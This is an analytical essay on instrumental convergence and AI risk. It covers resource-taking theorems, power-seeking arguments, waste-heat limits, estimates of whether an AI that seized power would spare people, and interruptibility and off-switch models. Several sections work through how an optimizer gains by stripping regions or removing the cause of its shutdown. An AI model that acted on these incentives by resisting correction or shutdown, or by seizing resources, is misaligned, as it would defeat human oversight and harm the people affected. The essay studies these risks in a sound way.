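A null action brings in no resources beyond those the agent put in. Leaving H alone is a null action, and so is burning down a forest for no gain. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to start, gives back everything the agent puts in at each step, and at least once yields something new. Informally, it is an activity that eventually returns more than it uses, as solar panels do once they have collected more energy than it took to make them. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to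 start is a free lunch.

Suppose the agent has a plan that takes nothing from H, and a cheap lunch is available in H that uses only resources the plan leaves idle. The agent can add the lunch to the plan without changing what it does elsewhere, because the lunch returns all the resources it uses. H may end up in a different state, but this doesn't change the agent's score. The new plan therefore does as well as the old one, which is Lemma 1.

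It follows almost immediately that if a best plan leaves room for a cheap lunch in H, then some best plan takes resources from H (Theorem 1). This result is weak because leaving H alone may be equally good. Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources from H would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. In that case, every best plan takes something from H.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that is not quite indifferent. If the gain elsewhere is larger than the largest difference that H's state can make to the score, every best plan still takes something from H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that none of this mathematics is difficult, and that anyone who already found Omohundro convincing will think it trivial.

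### Three widgets or six

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of widgets. It has three units of energy and needs one to make each widget. Stripping H uses two units and returns five.

| Plan | Energy left for widgets | Widgets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave H alone | 3 | 3 |
| Strip H | 3 − 2 + 5 = 6 | 6 |

An agent that is indifferent to H strips H of its resources. It would leave H alone if it valued an intact H over a stripped one by more than three widgets, or if extraction used more resources than it yielded, say two units used for one gained.

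This calculation doesn't include whether H is inhabited. H could be an asteroid, a pine forest or a city, and the agent needs to know only how much energy H contains and how to extract it. An optimizer unaware of people can work that out from physics. Its ignorance prevents it from planning to deceive the people in H, but it can strip H without deceiving anyone.

The theorems establish less than the widget example does. They show only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as a solar panel on an unused roof. Whether it takes enough to hurt anyone depends on how useful each further unit is and how hard it is to extract. An agent that needed only four widgets could stop after taking one unit, if H allowed that.

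### A universe of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example in which the agent takes nearly everything. In their Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s, with a weight for each region.

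Suppose every region has 100 cells, H has a weight of zero, the other regions have positive weights, and at least 100 cells outside H start as 0. Every best plan then burns all the cells in H, or all but one. Suppose instead that the agent stopped with two cells in H unburnt. If a 0 remained outside H, the agent could burn one of the two cells and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burnt a cell outside H, because the other 98 cells in H could not have supplied enough energy to change 100 zeros. It would have done better to spare that cell and burn the two in H.

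If the agent gives H a positive weight, it still burns some of H's cells and sets the others to 1, again leaving at most one 0. If the people in H liked their particular mixture of 0s and 1s, they lose it with or without the positive weight. Valuing H therefore protects it only if the agent values roughly what the people in H value.

Extraction is unusually easy in the Bit Universe because the last cell is no harder to burn than the first. Real deposits usually get harder to exploit as they run down, so a miner interested only in gain eventually stops. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would stop early enough to protect the Earth. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter hold about 100 million joules, about as much energy as three litres of petrol.

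The same calculation is also a reply to Tipler. Suppose the widget maker finds an asteroid with a thousand units of energy. It can now make 1,003 widgets if it leaves H alone and 1,006 if it strips H, so stripping H is still the better plan. Abundant resources elsewhere protect H only if stripping H as well would leave the agent with fewer widgets. That might happen if all the agent's machines are busy on the asteroid, but an agent that can build more machines would soon have some to spare.

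### Why trade lasts only while it pays more

Hall and Waser's hope fits the same model. Suppose the people in H will sell energy, so that a widget maker with three units can spend one on goods for H and get three back. They can also defend themselves, so stripping H would take more energy and damage some of what the widget maker wants.

| Plan | Energy left for widgets | Widgets |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with H | 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 | 5 |
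| Strip H against strong resistance | 3 − 3 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Strip H against weak resistance | 3 − 2 + 5 = 6 | 6 |

The agent trades while resistance is strong, but if it becomes powerful enough that the same resistance hardly matters, it strips H of its resources, even though its objective hasn't changed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser's view is reasonable as long as the agent is not much stronger than the whole human race. Beyond that point, they expect it to take whatever yields the most, regardless of whether H stays fit to live in.

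Repeated trade makes the people safer, but only for a time. If trade brings in two extra units every year, ten years of it are worth far more than the three extra units from stripping H once. But the model scores only the final state, and every plan has a last step, so the best plan is to trade for ten years and strip H at the end, provided the agent still can.

The same condition applies to the copper designer, which takes account of farmers only as long as it has to buy their land.

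### What the model assumes the agent knows

An agent in this model knows how H will respond to every action it might take. If people live in H, the agent also knows how they will respond, whether they accept an offer, call the army or cut a cable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the first agent has some general method of predicting what happens in regions that contain them, and that a perfect maximizer would have to be more or less omniscient. Their results indicate what a system would do if it could work out how, but not when a limited system would be able to work that out.

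A system unaware of people would fail to anticipate how they respond. Suppose the inhabitants of H react to the first excavator by cutting the power line, so that stripping H returns one unit instead of five. An agent that foresaw this would leave H alone, since stripping it would leave the agent with 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 widgets instead of 3. The unaware agent expects five units, so it strips H, damaging it and ending up with fewer widgets. Deterrence works only on a system that can predict the punishment, so not knowing about people can lead an agent to harm them when it would otherwise have been deterred.

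An optimizer that doesn't know about humans would also find it difficult to trade with them. It might discover that coal appears at a certain gate when it leaves copper there, but it could not negotiate or understand a refusal.

On the other hand, an agent that knows how people resist can plan around them. It might reassure the inhabitants until its machines are in place, or disable the power line's controls first. The unaware agent can't plan this, so people have a better chance of stopping it. The model does not show this benefit of the agent's ignorance to people, because its agent has full knowledge from the start.

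### Whether most goals favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume the agent's objective is given. Omohundro and Bostrom made a broader claim that covers agents whose objectives nobody knows. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems that seem to support the broader claim. The philosopher Thorstad gives a simplified account of these theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

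In Turner's setting, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state is roughly how much reward the agent could expect to collect from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over the reward functions it might have. To show that a claim holds for most objectives, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states and count how many of the resulting objectives satisfy it.

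For example, suppose one door leads to a room with a single prize, another leads to a room with two, and the agent may keep one prize. The best prize is in the two-prize room in four of the six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the prizes, so most assignments favour the second door. More generally, if one region contains a relabelled copy of every path available in another, and no third choice leads to either, at least as many assignments favour entering the larger region as the smaller one. Being switched off is like entering a room with one prize, so people also cite the theorems in arguments about shutdown. But the theorems do not prove that agents will take resources from others, which Turner and colleagues offer as a conjecture.

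Thorstad objects that the count depends on how someone chooses to represent the possible states. Suppose a designer replaces the switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, most shuffles now favour going there, so the danger has an easy remedy. Someone might reply that the number of these states wouldn't sway a sensible agent, because counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it gives up the method of counting states that produced the original result.

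He also doubts that counting shuffled rewards predicts what any particular agent will do. For example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing and his ability to learn made the swapped values unlikely.

This is a good objection to treating an AI's objective as randomly chosen, but it gives little reason to think H is safe. The widget maker's objective is known, and it is indifferent to H. Theorem 2 requires that indifference and a useful source of energy that is easy to obtain. It does not involve counting other objectives. Thorstad does not argue against Benson-Tilsen and Soares in his published paper, but he answers them in a longer version that he supplies on request.

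### How much power predicts

Tarsney (2025) thinks the earlier theorems depend too heavily on particular environments, such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's separate regions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he looks for a claim that assumes less about the environment. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

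If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with a random objective is more likely to choose the first. It is certain to do so if the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction. Extra energy or money might widen it this way, since both help with almost anything, although Tarsney warns that this is an idealization.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by how much power they give the agent. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving an even chance of the other two. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. An agent that likes two outcomes equally and dislikes the third prefers the first option, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only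 an 80 percent chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives a 60 percent chance of that outcome instead of 50. Nobody can say which option random agents tend to prefer without knowing more about their objectives.

Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any objective. It may predict little in a crowded world where no agent can gain that much power and trying is risky. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would defer to the others, each has the power to choose the toppings. H is different because energy used to make a widget can't also heat a house.

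Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds less to worry about. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them brings in resources. But Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later.

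As an example of the last of these, if Sia sees ten prizes on successive days and may keep only one, it takes the first only if it wants that one most, which happens one time in ten. But a preference for further choices differs from a preference for survival or wealth. The same bias could make Sia play Russian roulette if each round it survived led to another decision and the safe option ended the game.

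Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many things, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it gathered resources first. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, only the final state counts, so time spent gathering resources does not matter unless a state includes a record of it.

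His remaining objection is that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a "small world", in which the agent's desires concern outcomes and cannot depend on which act brought them about. In the real world, an AI calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take people's atoms. That possibility matters if desires are random. It is much less likely to protect the neighbours of a copper plant, because "cost per tonne" does not include how the saving was made. The copper designer would count a delay only as an interest cost.

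### Catastrophic goal pursuit

Thorstad breaks the usual argument into three claims: power would help with most goals, many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. He calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the leading arguments for it fail. The second claim is also harder to establish than the first, because agents have several goals and will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help Thorstad with his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

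Like valuing H, having enough of those scruples leads the agent to give up the extra three widgets. An agent that values only the number of widgets has no such scruples, so this part of Thorstad's argument offers no reassurance about an indifferent agent. His point about degree still holds. Taking five units of energy from one region falls far short of disempowering humanity, and the theorems do not establish how much an agent will take or whether anyone can stop it.

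The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours so that it can run as many trials as possible. Thorstad replies that such examples assume a system with a primitive grasp of instructions, whereas language models understand morality well. When he put the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone and explained that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering.

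A conversation like this shows that a model can recognize what is wrong with a plan, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do while carrying out a long task with real machinery. Even if Thorstad's reply is correct, it does not apply to a system that knows nothing about people. GPT-4o could object because it had learned from human writing what people are and what they suffer. The developers of STEM AI would deliberately leave that material out of its training data.

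A copper designer that doesn't know about humans, told to make copper as cheaply as possible, could not work out that the company also wants the town to keep its electricity. The company would have to include the town's supply in the objective or deny the designer access to the cable.

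## How much environmental change would kill people, and whether they would be spared

An indifferent agent gains from taking resources, but whether anyone dies depends on the amounts involved. Putting a solar panel on an unused roof counts as taking resources and kills no one. A town that loses its power cable is in trouble, but most of its people will live. For the planet as a whole, the easiest amount to calculate is heat.

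### Heating the planet with machines

Nearly all the energy that a furnace, a motor or a computer uses ends up as heat. In the long run the Earth has to radiate away as much energy as it receives, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Extra heat therefore warms the planet until it radiates the extra amount too. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for this. With the present average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) filled in, it reads:

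Warming = 288 × [(1 + added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, a six-thousandth as much, and the heat from this warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. If energy use grew until the added heat equalled 10 percent of absorbed sunlight, the planet would warm by about 7 °C.

Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research. The table's last two columns follow from the formula and today's energy use.

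| Warming | Expected effect | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 9% | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 18% | 10 |
| 42 °C | The planet begins to lose its liquid water | 72% | 12 |

The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would trap more heat. It gives 0.36 °C for the United States and western Europe in 2100, while detailed simulations gave between 0.44 and 0.54 °C. But 12 °C would not kill everyone. People could move towards the poles, or stay in cooled buildings if they still had the energy to run them.

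An indifferent optimizer would have little reason to stop at either of the first two levels. Heat engines are only slightly less efficient in warmer surroundings. An ideal power station with steam at 800 kelvin turns 64 percent of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 288 kelvin, and 62.5 percent when they are 12 degrees warmer. That warming would make much of the Earth uninhabitable but reduce the station's output by about 2 percent.

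Better machines would not help much either. If engineers cut the waste heat from every process to a tenth, energy use could double another 3.3 times before the planet reached the same temperature. That is a short delay if energy use is doubling quickly.

### Land, water and air

Solar power is a partial exception, since it uses sunlight that the Earth would mostly absorb anyway. Perfectly black and efficient panels would add only about 30 percent as much heat as burning fuel for the same power, because they absorb light that the planet would otherwise reflect. Panels that convert a fifth of the light lose most or all of this advantage, because they have to darken five times the area.

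Solar panels also need land. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the globe. Panels that converted a fifth of it would need about 300,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Italy, to supply today's energy use. After energy use had doubled nine times, they would need 154 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the land on Earth. The actual areas would be larger, because these figures ignore the light that clouds and air block. An optimizer could build on deserts first or float panels on the sea, but one indifferent to people would choose between desert and farmland by whichever took fewer resources.

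Fresh water could run short a little earlier. If industry got rid of its heat by evaporating water, today's energy use would evaporate about 260 cubic kilometres a year. The world's rivers carry roughly 40,000 cubic kilometres a year to the sea, and energy use would have to double a little over seven times to evaporate that much. The water would fall again as rain, though not necessarily where people live, and industrial plants on the coast could use seawater instead.

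Changing the air takes the least energy of all. The greenhouse gases that people have already released trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, while waste heat adds 0.04. Waste heat would have to double six times to match that. An optimizer that burned coal could therefore do great damage long before the heat from its furnaces warmed the planet directly.

### How fast automated industry could grow

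Energy use has grown by an average of 2 percent a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, nine doublings would take about 315 years, giving people time to notice and change course. The argument for worrying sooner depends on machines that build more machines.

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and argues that it could also operate robots. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show how much steel, machine tools and electricity an industry needs to expand, and what the steel mill needs in turn. From this he calculates how fast these industries together could grow if robots did all the work and their output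 was reinvested in expansion.

He estimates that output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to well under two years, and giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two. The present economy grows much more slowly mainly because a new factory is useless without people to staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the doubling time.

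Growth would be slower at first because few robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If the other seven doublings took one to two years each, energy use would reach the 6 °C level after 13 to 20 years. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for output doubling every week and the limits natural resources might set.

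Nine doublings is a long way to extrapolate from tables that describe the United States in 2017. Binder expects new technology to overturn his assumptions within a few doublings, and energy use need not rise in proportion to output. To the objection that some tasks will resist automation, he replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. The other doublings depend on his expectation that engineers will have automated the remaining tasks by then.

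His scenario also relies on people at the start. Investors bid for machine tools, and factories may even hire more workers during the boom. An optimizer unaware of people could not bid for tools or hire workers, so it would have to start with whatever machines somebody had given it and expand using only what those machines could dig up and build. This makes the early stage harder, but once the optimizer controlled a complete set of self-copying factories, it would not need to hire or persuade anyone.

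### Birds that vanished before anyone described them

Writers on AI risk often point to what people have done to other species. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares mentions horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them. The remaining horses are there because some people like them. Wild birds better illustrate the effects of indifference, because people wiped out many bird species unintentionally.

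Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, estimate that about 1,430 bird species, or one in nine, have died out in the past 126,000 years, nearly all of them at least partly because of people. They counted some of these from bones and written records, and estimated the other 55 percent, about 790 species, by comparing thoroughly searched islands with poorly searched ones. The largest wave of extinctions came around the year 1300, when settlers reached islands in the eastern Pacific, and for a time species vanished about 80 times faster than they would have without people.

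*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* reports that 279 bird species and subspecies have disappeared, or may have, since 1500, and that many more probably died out in that period before scientists had described them.

The causes that matter for the comparison with AI are hunting, clearing land and introducing rats. Hunters have to notice a bird to catch it, but farmers who burn a forest to plant crops, and sailors whose ships carry rats ashore, can kill birds without noticing them. The total from Cooke and colleagues combines all three causes, so it can't be used to show that clearing land killed more species than hunting did. On many islands, the same settlers did all three.

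"Undiscovered" here means only that science has no record of the species. The people who lived beside those birds may have known them well, and eaten them, so the figure of 55 percent does not measure how many species people destroyed without knowing they existed. It does show that people can destroy many species before anyone catalogs them.

The comparison fails in other ways too. More than 80 percent of bird species live on continents, but about 90 percent of the recorded extinctions happened on islands, where birds had small ranges and no experience of rats or people. Humans live almost everywhere, and they could move, build shelters, work out what is harming them and attack the machines responsible. In these respects people resemble the continental species, most of which survived. Waste heat would weaken that advantage, because it would warm every continent at once.

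We also cannot infer how an indifferent optimizer would behave from the eight in nine species that remain. Some survive because people protect them, and others because people have not yet found it worthwhile to use their habitats.

### Whether Earth would keep its sunlight

Some people expect an AI that expands beyond the Earth to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large, but Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. His example is an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger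 $77, but that is no reason to expect him to, and the same reasoning applies to the AI.

To buy its sunlight from the AI, humanity would have to turn that light into something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Horses failed a similar test when their work stopped covering the cost of their hay. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. But Yudkowsky points out that this theorem assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land.

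It also doesn't help much if one AI stops at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky says its developer would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to the Arnault example. One noted that he has given tens of millions to charity, and another that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. Both objections are fair, but they concern a man who cares about some other people. Yudkowsky's point is that an agent has no reason to make even a small sacrifice unless it wants something in return.

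Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that framing but draws the opposite conclusion. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, so a very slight preference for sparing them would be enough to prevent it. He puts a trillionth of humanity's income at $100 a year, and humanity spends more than that on many things it hardly cares about. He also thinks few plausible minds would care nothing at all for the civilization that created them. Soares answers that his essay was about complete indifference. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of them instead of keeping the originals.

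In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely AIs would be to spare people after seizing power against their developers' wishes. He agrees that if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing people would delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to do so, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them. He gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Adding deaths during the takeover and from other causes, he arrives at a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dead on average.

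These numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 percent chance of slight caring. A reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would lower the chance that slight motives exist and suffice from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

Slight caring might also lead an AI to preserve people in a way they would not choose. Greenblatt allows that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or store them as computer simulations, which would take even fewer resources.

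### When sparing people stops being cheap

A billionth is a share of everything an AI might reach in the long run. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's entire output, but the Earth would become dangerously hot after nine or ten doublings. During those early doublings, the machines would still be on the Earth, which would supply nearly everything they used. Christiano therefore thinks people are more likely to die from a climate ruined by rapid industrialization than from a Dyson sphere. An AI that cared mostly about the next few years, or a copper designer with a quarterly target, would give up much of what it wanted by industrializing more slowly.

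Competition also increases how much an AI loses by sparing people. If output doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month falls about 6 percent behind a rival that does not. If output doubles every week, the same pause leaves it with a twentieth of its rival's output. The delay could be fatal to the AI that waits, even though a month matters little to the AIs as a group. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

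### What an unaware system could act on

An AI has to know that people exist to be kind to them, buy anything from them, or keep them alive for somebody else who will pay. An alien could in principle pay for an untouched planet without mentioning its inhabitants, but the AI would still need to understand that it was dealing with someone. An optimizer unaware of people has none of these motives, so Greenblatt's 85 percent figure does not apply to it, leaving only the part of his argument in which everyone dies.

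One reason Bensinger gives for an optimizer to kill people is that they might build a rival machine. A system that has never represented people cannot decide to kill them for that reason, but it could still remove whatever keeps breaking its machines without knowing what that is.

An optimizer would give up very little by sparing the Earth, whether or not it knows about people, because the amount depends on geometry and rates of growth. An optimizer with no use for a sunlit Earth would still not spare it, even if taking it added only a ten-billionth to its resources. But a very weak motive to spare the Earth could be enough, and that motive would not have to involve people.

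Designers could, for instance, give the optimizer a small penalty for changing the Earth's temperature or the sunlight it receives. This penalty would not include a model of humans. If Greenblatt is right about how little an optimizer would give up by sparing people, even a tiny penalty could be enough for one that is patient and has no rivals. But the designers would have to penalize changes to the right quantities, because an optimizer could hold temperature and sunlight steady and still cover the farmland with panels, using mirrors elsewhere to reflect the extra heat.

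## How a learner can come to prevent interruption without a concept of people

People who saw an optimizer covering their farmland with solar panels would probably try to switch it off. An optimizer unaware of people could not predict this, but it could learn that its reward stops after certain events and that some of its actions make those events rarer.

### What switching off does to a score

The reinforcement learner from the earlier example controls a furnace and receives only temperatures, gas flows and a reward. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the furnace runs well. At each step there is also a 5 percent chance of an interruption, meaning any outside event that stops, alters or overrides what a system is doing. In this example the interruption is permanent, and no reward follows it. The learner's data look the same whether the shift manager pressed the stop button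 or a battery went flat.

Reinforcement learners usually count later rewards for less. With a discount of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99 percent of an immediate one, a reward two steps away for 99 percent of that, and so on. The value V of carrying on is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of carrying on afterwards, which the learner gets only if no interruption comes:

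V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × V

V = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 16.8

Now suppose the learner could spend five steps, earning nothing, on actions that remove the cause of the interruptions for good. An interruption might still come during those five steps. If none does, the learner earns 1 per step indefinitely, which is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. The value of this plan is:

0.9405⁵ × 100 ≈ 73.6

Removing the cause of interruption is worth more than four times as much as carrying on, and would still be worth slightly more if it took 29 unrewarded steps. No term in either calculation refers to a person. If the cause is a flat battery and the machine learns to spend the five steps going to the charger, its owner will be pleased, but the arithmetic is the same if the cause is the owner.

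The result does depend on the numbers, as the table shows for the same five-step plan.

| Discount | Chance of interruption per step | Value of carrying on | Value of removing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 16.8 | 73.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 100 | 95.1 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 6.9 | 4.6 |

A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gives too little weight to future rewards to give up five rewards now to prevent interruptions, but with a discount factor close enough to 1, doing so would be worthwhile even if interruptions came only once in a thousand steps.

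### Learning to disregard interruptions

Interruptions can also distort what a machine learns without leading it to remove their cause. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it brought boxes in.

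To solve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change to the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, a substitute policy, or rule for choosing actions, temporarily takes over. It might make the robot stop moving, for example. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such a learner acquires no reason to avoid the button or seek it out.

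Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. After each step, a method called Q-learning adds the reward the learner has just received to the discounted value of the best action available next. Another method, Sarsa, instead uses the discounted value of the action the learner actually takes next, even if an override chose that action.

A small example from the paper has two rooms and a discount of 0.5. The learner can stay in the first room and earn 0.9 a step, worth 1.8 in total. Without overrides, it can go into the second room and earn 1 a step, worth 2 in total. But suppose that half the time, overrides there force it to take an action that earns nothing.

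Q-learning estimates the value of entering the second room as 1 plus half the value of the best next action, or 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, with or without an override. After an override, Sarsa instead uses the value of the forced action, which is only 1, so its estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Averaged over steps with and without overrides, Sarsa's estimate is at most 1.75, so it learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

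Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while following another one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible by having it update with an action drawn from its own policy, regardless of the action the override imposed. Neither method needs information about who pressed the button or why, so this protection can be used in systems unaware of people.

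The proofs require a finite world in which the learner never stops exploring and can get from any state to any other. If an override always stopped the learner at the same place, it would never find out what lies beyond, so the override must sometimes fail at random early in training. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the override works nine times in ten once the learner has visited a state 100 times, and 99 times in 100 after 10,000 visits. That failure rate may be acceptable in a simulator but is less acceptable near a real furnace. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether their approach extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that no computer could run, which learns to do well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate.

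The result also does not cover the permanent shutdown in the furnace example, because that shutdown changes what follows from the learner's action rather than overriding the action itself. A Q-learner whose rewards end at shutdown would learn the value of 16.8 like any other learner, and would gain from removing the cause of the shutdown.

### A reason to wait for a person's decision

A safely interruptible learner merely disregards interruptions when learning how to act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a positive reason to allow them. The robot in the paper is meant to do whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is.

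Suppose the robot has a plan for a smelter and thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. She knows which value is correct. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or show her the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 | 2 |
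| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Waits for her decision | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 | 5 |
| Waits for a random event that stops half of all plans | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 | 1 |

Waiting for her is best because she stops only the bad plan. Her decision gives the robot information about its objective that it could not work out alone. A random event, such as lightning, stops good and bad plans equally often, so it gives the robot no information and wastes half of the plan's average value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, if the robot treats the person as an ordinary part of its surroundings, whose choice is unrelated to the plan's quality, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options.

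A system without a human model therefore loses this reason to defer. A learner might still discover by trial and error that its plans turn out better when it waits, but only if its reward depends on how good each plan was for the person. It could then use her decisions as it would a thermometer reading, without representing the person who makes them.

The copper designer would not make this discovery, because its objective is cost per tonne, and a person who stops a cheap, dirty plant gives it no information about cost. Even a detailed model of people would not help, since the designer is already certain of its objective, and judged by that objective, the person has made a mistake.

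The robot's deference also depends on how well the person chooses. In the example, waiting is worth 3.4 if she chooses wrongly 20 percent of the time. At 40 percent, waiting is worth only 1.8, and the robot does better to go ahead. People would sometimes want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has.

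Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. In the game, the person's decision is also the only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### Override as a cost for almost any goal

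Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent's goal hardly matters to whether human override is a cost. In simplified form, his calculation is:

Expected achievement = X − v × L

The agent can expect to achieve X − vL, where X is how much of its goal it would achieve if nobody ever overrode it, v is the chance of an override, and L is the average loss when one happens. If an agent would make 100 tonnes of copper without intervention, and there is a 10 percent chance that people intervene and reduce its output by 40 tonnes, its expected output is 96 tonnes. With a 5 percent chance of intervention, it would be 98. The same subtraction applies to an agent that makes paperclips or proves theorems, as long as its goal takes time and requires the agent to keep working on it.

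This resembles the informal argument that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to keep running, but Clark states the conditions more carefully. He excludes goals that by definition require people to exist and do well. The comparison also holds fixed people's ability to intervene, how much a typical intervention hinders the agent, and everything people supply, such as electricity and spare parts.

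His most important condition is that the agent treats its objective as settled, meaning that it assigns no value to an override for correcting either the goal or the agent's mistakes in pursuing it. An agent that is certain of its goal can still fail this condition. Suppose each intervention loses the agent 40 tonnes but catches a fault that would have lost it 50. The agent then gains 10 tonnes per intervention and can expect 101 tonnes with oversight, against 100 without. The robot in the off-switch game also fails the condition, because it treats the person's decision as information about what it should do.

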